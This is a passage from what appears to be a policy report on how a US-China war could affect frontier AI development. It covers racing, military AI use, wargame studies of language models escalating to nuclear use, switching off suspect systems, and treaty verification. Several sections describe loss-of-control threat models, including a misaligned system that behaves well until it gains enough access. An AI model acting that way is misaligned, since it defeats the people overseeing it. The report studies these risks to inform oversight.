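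### The case for racing and the case against

According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing usually assume that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that their country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI.

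*Against racing to AGI* describes the view of those who support racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The numbers below show only which outcomes a country prefers. The paper then lowers two of these numbers, because a race would add several kinds of catastrophic risk and winning might not bring domination.

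| What the country and its rival do | Value to the country, according to supporters | Value after the paper's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only the country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

After these changes, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races, because racing then gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The paper does not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because it argues that no government is bound to race. It also argues that holding back makes the other side less likely to race.

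War weakens that reply more than any other part of the paper's case. Mutual restraint needs some trust, and there was little even in peacetime. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese experts saw it as an attempt to contain China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. During a war, each government would have more reason to treat an offer to pause as a trick.

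An enemy may want to race but lack the means. An American government that knew Chinese laboratories were short of chips could slow down without relying on Chinese goodwill. Supporters of racing would have to show that the enemy was close to finishing, and wartime intelligence might not be good enough to establish whether it was.

Supporters of racing can also argue that winning would reduce the risk of disaster if their side would be more careful. Suppose an American system had a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a Chinese one 40%, and each country was equally likely to finish first. The overall risk would be 30%. If racing raised the American chance of winning to 80%, the overall risk would fall as long as haste left the American system's risk below 27.5%. This is the strongest safety argument for racing, but it fails if both governments believe it, because then both cut their precautions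 and neither gains much of a lead.

Slowing development would also delay the advanced models that alignment researchers need to study. *Against racing to AGI* partly accepts this point but argues that a race leaves less time to study each generation of models. It adds that tests for dangerous behaviour help only if someone can stop the project when a model fails them. A wartime government that had ruled out stopping could not act on test results showing that its system was dangerous.

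### The Manhattan Project

Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The project is the closest historical case of scientists building a weapon of unknown power during a great-power war. Its record offers some evidence both for and against Zhao's warning.

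In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and so could not spread.

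Katzke and Futerman note that Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. In the race model's terms, Compton's enmity was below 1 even in the middle of a war with Nazi Germany. Hitler may have had similar worries. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the idea that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a "glowing star". Germany limited its bomb programme mainly because its scientists did not expect to finish in time, so this fear was probably not decisive.

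The episode shows that wartime leaders can take an existential risk seriously. But they did not have to choose between safety and speed, because a few physicists could check the danger on paper while everyone else kept working. The episode is therefore weak evidence that they would have stopped the project over a risk they could not rule out. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI system. Even in nuclear physics, such calculations sometimes failed. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

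The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after its original reason disappears. The Allies learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to beat, but the project carried on. Oppenheimer later said that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

The United States still had reasons to want the bomb because it was still fighting Japan. But Japan was nowhere near building one, so the race was over. If the only purpose had been to build the bomb before a rival did, the project could have slowed down. A wartime AI programme might likewise continue at full speed after the enemy's had collapsed, because by then generals and politicians would have other plans for it.

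Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. Many scientists had doubts, but almost none quit over them, and the doubts barely affected the pace of the work. This precedent gives a government little reason to rely on its scientists to refuse an unsafe AI project.

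The Trinity test of the first atomic bomb was under ordinary deadline pressure. President Harry Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer recalled "incredible pressure" to finish before the conference. Thunderstorms on the night of the test raised the risk that rain would carry radioactive fallout onto nearby communities. The organisers waited an hour and a half for the weather to improve, but did not postpone the test to another day.

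Two scientists at Los Alamos died in accidents with the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, who was working alone at night against the rules, dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto it and set off a burst of radiation. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the core when the screwdriver slipped. Colleagues had warned him about this method. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

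Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the pressure to win the war cannot be their direct cause. They fit better with the idea that habits formed in a hurried project persist after the hurry ends. The laboratory had checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, yet it let staff handle a nearly critical core with a screwdriver. Leaders of an AI project might similarly guard against the one catastrophe they had all discussed while being careless about daily routines that could lead to another.

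## Using unproven AI systems in combat and command

War would change what governments allow AI systems to do, as well as how companies build them. A model trained as a general assistant could start picking targets, writing intelligence reports or directing other AI agents without any change to the model. The evidence on these uses is more direct than the evidence on most effects of a great-power war, because armed forces have used AI heavily in Ukraine and Iran. But the known failures in those wars were errors rather than loss of control, and neither war was between great powers.

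### How war could weaken control

Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways war could lead to loss of control of AI: armed forces deploy it too early, give it too much access and autonomy, and find its failures harder to notice and stop. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not quantify the risk. The paper is about smaller wars, in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Each pathway requires the countries or militias fighting to obtain highly capable AI, which is uncertain for them but not for the United States or China.

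Armed forces are likely to deploy AI too early if making it safe takes time or reduces its capability, and if their leaders fear defeat more than misalignment. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that war could have the opposite effect, since commanders might prefer a slower system they can rely on. They are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that AI competition already creates. The argument is stronger for a great-power war because defeat would be worse and the government could take a new model straight from the laboratory, while a militia has to wait until somebody releases or leaks one.

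Greater access and autonomy would mean letting a system read more secrets, give orders or act without approval. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most likely in fragile states, where a long war leaves too few officials to do the work or to supervise the AI that replaces them. This reasoning applies less to the United States and China, which have far more staff but would be short of time and working communications. If the enemy jammed radio links and destroyed satellites, weapons that need a link to an operator would stop working, and a commander might have to choose between using autonomous weapons and going without.

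In a smaller war, outsiders may not see a failure, may be unable to tell whether AI caused it, and may have no safe or lawful way to shut the system down. In a great-power war, the legal problem mostly disappears because each power has clear authority over its own systems. Finding the cause of a failure would be harder, however, because hacking or deception by a capable enemy could explain almost any strange behaviour. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that AI systems could interact in unpredicted ways. The United States and China could not test for such interactions in advance, since neither has the other's military systems.

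### AI in the Ukraine and Iran wars

Jamming has already pushed weapons towards autonomy in Ukraine. Many drones carry software that keeps them on target for the last few hundred metres after the pilot loses the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such software raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Few commanders would turn down a gain that large because the software was new.

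By 2025, one operator in some Ukrainian units would choose a target and a group of drones would coordinate the attack. Kempkey and colleagues describe this as the first known routine use of swarms in combat, and say nobody has yet observed swarms choosing and attacking targets without any human input. These drones pose almost no risk of loss of control, because their software does one narrow task and has little information about anything else.

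In the Iran war, American forces used a frontier model, Claude, much closer to command. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that they have used AI more in that war than in any before it. Claude sifted satellite images, intercepted signals and other data to flag possible targets for commanders. Military Times cites a report that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

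One early missile strike hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found two main failures, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and separate computer systems did not share data. Officers also reportedly drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to Military Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people rather than AI.

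The strike shows how a human check can fail when targets arrive quickly, but on this evidence it was not an AI failure. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, especially if it had chosen many of the targets before the war. But ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a building has become a school. AI might help with the checking, for example by finding the missed note.

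### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

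The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarizes CNN's account most fully. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. Troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and found the mistake. Officials called off the operation.

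CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its report also did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

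The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's sources and may be too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients on board. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Boarding a ship by force in 2026 would have been more dangerous, though it too might have led only to a diplomatic crisis.

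In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) emphasises that people supervised the AI throughout. The chatbot could not send anyone to the ship, and no one has suggested that it had aims of its own. It produced an error, and a chain of people acted on it. Experienced analysts stopped them, so the case is also evidence that human review can work.

Overreliance on AI and time pressure could make such review less reliable. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton research that found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. In January, before the Iran war, Hegseth announced a plan to give advanced AI tools to the Pentagon's three million personnel. According to CNN's sources, no single set of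 rules governs how personnel use these tools.

If the United States and China were already at war, the US Navy would not need a report of nuclear cargo before stopping a Chinese ship. The most dangerous errors would concern nuclear forces, such as a false report that China was moving missiles out of their bases to launch them. Leaders might have only minutes to decide, and taking time to recheck the evidence would itself seem risky.

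### Language models in simulated crises

Most nuclear-armed states say that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence the advice those people receive. Researchers have therefore tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models lead fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China wargame. Both studies used models that are now obsolete. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to study legal risk and moral harm in language models' military decisions.

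In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told that this was an accident.

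At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be as mild as an alert, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents turned GPT-5.2's smaller nuclear steps into a full attack.

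Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The effect matters because wars create deadlines, such as the arrival of enemy reinforcements.

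*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models with separate multiple-choice questions about real countries. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 questions by varying the country and the wording. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

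The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

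Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games but in less than 2% of Jensen's answers, partly because each game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and from the setting of Payne's games, where a crisis could worsen from turn to turn and the rules rewarded winning.

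Simulations like these can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, the name of a country or when the model is asked again. An army could use such results to reject a model or to require several runs before anyone reads its advice. The simulations cannot measure how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. Neither study gave people the same test for comparison or put a model in a real headquarters, where officers could question or ignore it. A model might also behave differently if it had evidence that the missiles were real. Jensen and colleagues say their findings apply only to the model versions they tested.

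### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot was an established system that the US Army had used for about two decades. It could identify incoming objects and fire at them with little human input.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the plane's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their picture of the airspace was incomplete because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

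On 2 April another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the events in *Army of None*. After the first shooting, crews had kept their launchers on standby. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once.

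The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot missile operators to trust the system's software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 allied flights. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low rate of false alarms would endanger their pilots. The board also said the identification system had often performed badly in training exercises, so the Army had seen the weakness before the war and had not fixed it.

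The Patriot case supports the idea that war exposes people to failures in systems they thought they understood. It is weaker evidence that armed forces rush new systems into service. It also shows that a person in the chain of command is a weak safeguard when a fast machine leaves the operator a minute to decide and training has taught the operator to agree with the computer.

### Why armed forces might be careful

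Commanders want weapons they can control, because an uncontrolled one can kill their own troops and lose a battle. Armed forces also have long experience of testing weapons. Since the 1980s, American law has required realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production. A 2023 Pentagon directive added that autonomous weapons should undergo realistic testing and that many need approval from senior officials.

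These safeguards have weaknesses. The directive allowed the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which would be easy to claim during a great-power war. In May 2025, in peacetime, Hegseth also ordered staff cuts of about half at the office that oversees operational testing.

Combat can make up for poor testing by revealing faults quickly, as it does for Ukrainian drone makers, but only if officials listen to the feedback. American submarines entered the Second World War with torpedoes that ran too deep and often failed to explode. Captains complained from the first months, but the Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews, and fixing all the main faults took almost two years.

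Even an attentive army would struggle to find rare failures. If a system fails with probability p per use, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The Patriot's two fatal mistakes in about 41,000 flights amount to a rate of roughly one in 20,000.

| How often the system fails | Chance of seeing a failure in 20 uses | In 1,000 uses | In 60,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
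| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| Only in a situation that has not yet arisen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters most for loss of control, because a misaligned system might obey until it had enough access to do something else. Each successful mission would falsely reassure commanders and give them a reason to extend its access. They would drop systems that made obvious mistakes in combat and use this one more widely. If an army had installed the same model in thousands of places, all the copies might fail together, leaving no early case to learn from.

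Feedback is also slower in headquarters than at the front. A drone pilot can see a miss, but an officer who orders a strike on a model's advice may never learn whether it hit the right building. If nobody had checked the false report on the Chinese ship, the error would have gone unnoticed until the boarding party opened the cargo. The more capable a model is, the more likely an army is to use it for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, where results are hardest to judge.

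### Whether a state at war would switch a system off

The Iran war showed how quickly a military can come to depend on an AI model. Hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, US Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in the first strikes on Iran, according to a report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that the Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude, and that an internal memo hinted that its uses included nuclear weapons and missile defence.

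The government wanted to remove Claude over a contract dispute, so this case does not show how it would respond to a safety warning. But removing an AI system because of a safety warning would be just as difficult in practice, and more difficult in a war with China, which could exploit any gap in American intelligence or air defence much more effectively than Iran could.

Leaders might hesitate to switch off an AI system that could be misaligned. Suppose switching it off would raise the chance of losing the war by ten percentage points, and leaving a misaligned system running would be as bad as losing. Leaders who weigh only these two dangers would switch it off only if they thought it more than 10% likely to be misaligned. If they considered leaving a misaligned system running five times as bad as defeat, the threshold would fall to 2%. It might be hard to convince a president that the risk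 is even that high, because evidence of concealed misalignment might consist of a few odd transcripts, which officers could attribute to enemy hacking.

The threshold also depends on what would replace the system. If a second model from another developer could take over within a day, switching off the first might raise the chance of defeat by only one percentage point. A probability of just over 1% that the first model is misaligned would then be enough to justify switching it off, even if misalignment were no worse than defeat. The armed forces would need to buy the replacement and practise with it before the war. It should also differ enough from the first model that the same hidden fault is unlikely to affect both.

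## International agreements on AI during and after a war

The United States and China have no AI treaty that a war could end. As of late 2026, they have two general understandings about human control of weapons, a dialogue that has barely started, and a promise to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. War would probably stop the dialogue and could leave calls on the line unanswered. The limits most likely to survive are those that each government would want to keep regardless of what the other did. The evidence comes from treaty law, agreements that held or collapsed in earlier conflicts, and proposals for checking AI that rival states have not yet tried with each other.

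### What exists in late 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set up a way to verify it. China conceded little by agreeing. It had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and it did not resume them as part of the agreement.

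Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi came to Washington that week, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that both governments then confirmed they would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

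China's commerce ministry said the dialogue held its first session in September and that it expected another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. This makes it vulnerable in a crisis, because sanctions would probably end the trade talks before any fighting began.

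Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no "major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

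Other governments have gone further in their written commitments. Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published a list a day later that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments. Developers who signed promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, and all signatories promised to share warnings of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no common risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration has no provisions on military use.

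On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and again urged a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The United States, China and Russia can each veto Council action, so the Council could not enforce such rules against any of them in a war.

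None of this restricts how fast either country builds frontier AI. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Peacetime rivalry has already prevented the kind of agreement that would slow development. War would damage AI diplomacy mainly by cutting contact between the two governments and delaying any later deal.

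### What war does to a treaty

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the UN, completed a set of articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties. Under Article 3, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. This rejects the older legal view that war cancelled treaties between the countries fighting it. If a treaty has a clause about wartime, that clause applies. Otherwise, whether the treaty stays in force depends on its subject, its purpose and the number of parties, and on how large and long the war is.

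The annex to the International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties lists twelve kinds of treaty that would normally continue at least in part during a war, including human rights treaties, environmental treaties and the laws of war. It does not list arms control treaties. A government that signed an AI treaty with its rival therefore could not assume that the treaty would remain in force once a war began, unless its text provided for this.

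The articles also let a defending state suspend obligations that interfere with its defence, and forbid an aggressor from dropping a treaty for its own benefit. In a war over Taiwan, both Washington and Beijing would claim to be the defender. No court with authority over both would settle the question in time to matter. The articles are not binding, though courts and governments may treat parts of them as a statement of existing law.

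Arms control treaties usually contain their own withdrawal clauses. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed either side to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A state can abandon a political statement, such as the one from Lima, without giving notice.

Governments have dropped cooperation in disputes that fell far short of war. On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drugs. Climate talks resumed that November. The senior military contacts, which are the most useful in an accident, stayed closed the longest, until after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. While they were closed,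 in February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon.

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after the United States and Russia had carried out 328 of them. In August 2022, while the United States was sending weapons and money to Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors back, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would still respect the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the United States did the same. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty expired in February 2026.

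The United States and Russia were not fighting each other directly, so a great-power war would presumably disrupt inspections more. New START also suggests that verification is the first part of an agreement to fail. Both governments kept saying they were observing the limit for three years after they had lost the means of confirming it. An AI agreement that depended on visits to data centres might lose its inspectors in the crisis before a war, just when each side most wanted to know what the other was doing.

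### Limits that held in earlier wars

Armies have sometimes observed limits on weapons even while fighting to destroy each other. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its possession, and many countries reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks in the Second World War, but they hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

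The ban alone cannot explain this. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops. Neither the prisoners nor the Chinese army could retaliate with gas. Britain could, and in May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that it would use gas on German cities if Germany gassed Soviet forces. Germany had invented nerve gas, which the Allies did not have, but a leading German chemist told Hitler in 1943 that they probably did. That mistake may have helped to restrain him.

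Gas also offered little military advantage. Soldiers had masks, the wind could turn, and an attacking army would have to advance through ground it had contaminated. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany, they advised against it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that military culture also mattered, because most armies had never made gas part of their plans for fighting. The American and Chinese armed forces, by contrast, are already building AI into theirs.

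An army attacked with gas knows within hours, although it may not know who is responsible. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas. More than 600 servicemen went to hospital with gas injuries and 83 of them died. Few people at the port knew about the cargo, so the doctors had to consider whether the Germans had dropped gas. An American medical officer, Stewart Alexander, traced the gas to an American shell. If the Allies had retaliated before investigating, the two sides' restraint in using gas might have ended that week.

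In the Second World War, the rules protecting prisoners of war were followed where each side held prisoners it could retaliate against. About 4% of British and American prisoners held by Germany died, compared with 58% of Soviet prisoners (some 3.3 million of 5.7 million). The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and its army held few Germans in the first months, when Soviet prisoners died in the greatest numbers. But Nazi racial policy was the main cause of the Soviet deaths, and fear of reprisals did little to restrain it.

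The rules could also survive violations. In October 1942 Germany shackled more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners because Allied raiders had tied up captured Germans. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in response, until Swiss mediation helped to end the dispute. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), which compares compliance across the wars of the twentieth century, finds that reciprocity works better when both sides have ratified a rule, and worse when individual soldiers can break it without orders. Any guard could mistreat a prisoner, whereas the use of gas was under central control.

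### Whether a limit on AI would hold

Restraint was therefore strongest where each side could detect a violation, could retaliate, and expected to gain little by violating the limit first. The table applies these conditions to four possible limits on AI. Its entries are judgements, because no state has followed such a limit in wartime.

| Limit | Would the enemy see a violation? | Could it reply in time? | What would cheating gain? |
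|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Within hours | Yes | Little |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Probably not | Not usefully | Little, unless leaders fear a surprise strike |
| No weapons that choose human targets alone | Sometimes | Yes, with similar weapons | A lot, if jamming cuts radio links |
| No attacks on listed data centres | At once | Yes | Depends on what runs there |
| A cap on the size of training runs | Perhaps, after months | Only if the run is unfinished | Possibly victory |

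Whether a state benefits from breaking a cap on training depends heavily on how long the enemy takes to find out. Suppose the state gains *a* each month until the enemy discovers the breach after *T* months. The enemy then drops the cap too, and the first state loses *b* each month until the war ends in month *L*. The first state comes out ahead if *aT* is greater than *b*(*L* − *T*), which means that *T* must be longer than *bL*/(*a* + *b*).

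In a 24-month war where the monthly gain from hidden cheating equals the monthly loss after discovery, a government benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than a year. If the monthly gain is three times the loss, the threshold falls to six months. The use of poison gas was discovered within hours, so cheating made sense only to a government that expected an enormous gain. A secret AI training run could last several months, and if the resulting system won the war, the government would have no later losses to fear. Leaders who expect defeat soon also have less to lose from discovery, so any limit is weakest for the side that is losing.

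Retaliation is also poorly suited to enforcing an AI agreement. A country attacked with poison gas could retaliate from its own stocks, but a country that discovered an illegal training run could respond only by starting its own, months behind, or by attacking the data centre. In wartime it would probably be trying to destroy that data centre anyway, so threatening to do so would not add any deterrence.

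These objections to limits on what a state builds in secret are weaker for limits on what it does to the enemy. Each side would notice at once if the other bombed a data centre that both had agreed to spare, and could retaliate the same day. In a similar agreement, signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every January. They kept doing so after they fought at Kargil in 1999. Data centres would be harder to protect by agreement, because the same chips can be used to run hospital systems and to choose military targets.

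### Checking up on an enemy

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten ways of checking on AI development by how much access they need. Five need no access: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their location or activity.

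| Method | What it can show | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | New buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Works until someone blinds or destroys the satellites |
| Sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Old records stay useful, new ones stop |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Intentions, hidden sites | Continues, at greater risk and with more false leads |
| Chips that report their location or work | Large training runs | Owners would probably disconnect them |
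| Inspectors | What the chips are running | Ends, unless both sides accept neutrals |

Inspectors provide by far the most information. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's account. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the chips, a sample of k chips has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of including at least one of them. For a run that used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The method only works if inspectors are allowed in and know where all the chips are.

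Chip records are less exact. Smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, enough for a very large training run that American officials could not detect from records of legal sales. However, if fighting destroyed Taiwan's chip plants, few new chips would reach either side, so a good prewar count would stay roughly right for longer. The main uncertainty would be how many chips China was making for itself and how many each side had lost.

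Satellites would still find a large new data centre under construction, but not a forbidden training run in an existing one. A country under attack might also camouflage its chips, even if it meant to keep the agreement. A wartime limit that relied on satellites would therefore have to apply to things visible from above, such as new sites beyond a certain size, and not to the models themselves.

Neutral inspection is conceivable during a war. Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross made more than 11,000 visits to prison camps during the Second World War. But the camps held few military secrets, and each government wanted news of its own people held by the enemy. An inspector at a data centre would learn its location, its defences and possibly the design of the host country's best weapon. Chips that report their location pose a similar problem, because the enemy could use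 a list of those locations to choose targets. Inspectors would have better prospects during a ceasefire, when both sides want reassurance and have stopped choosing targets.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of a settlement

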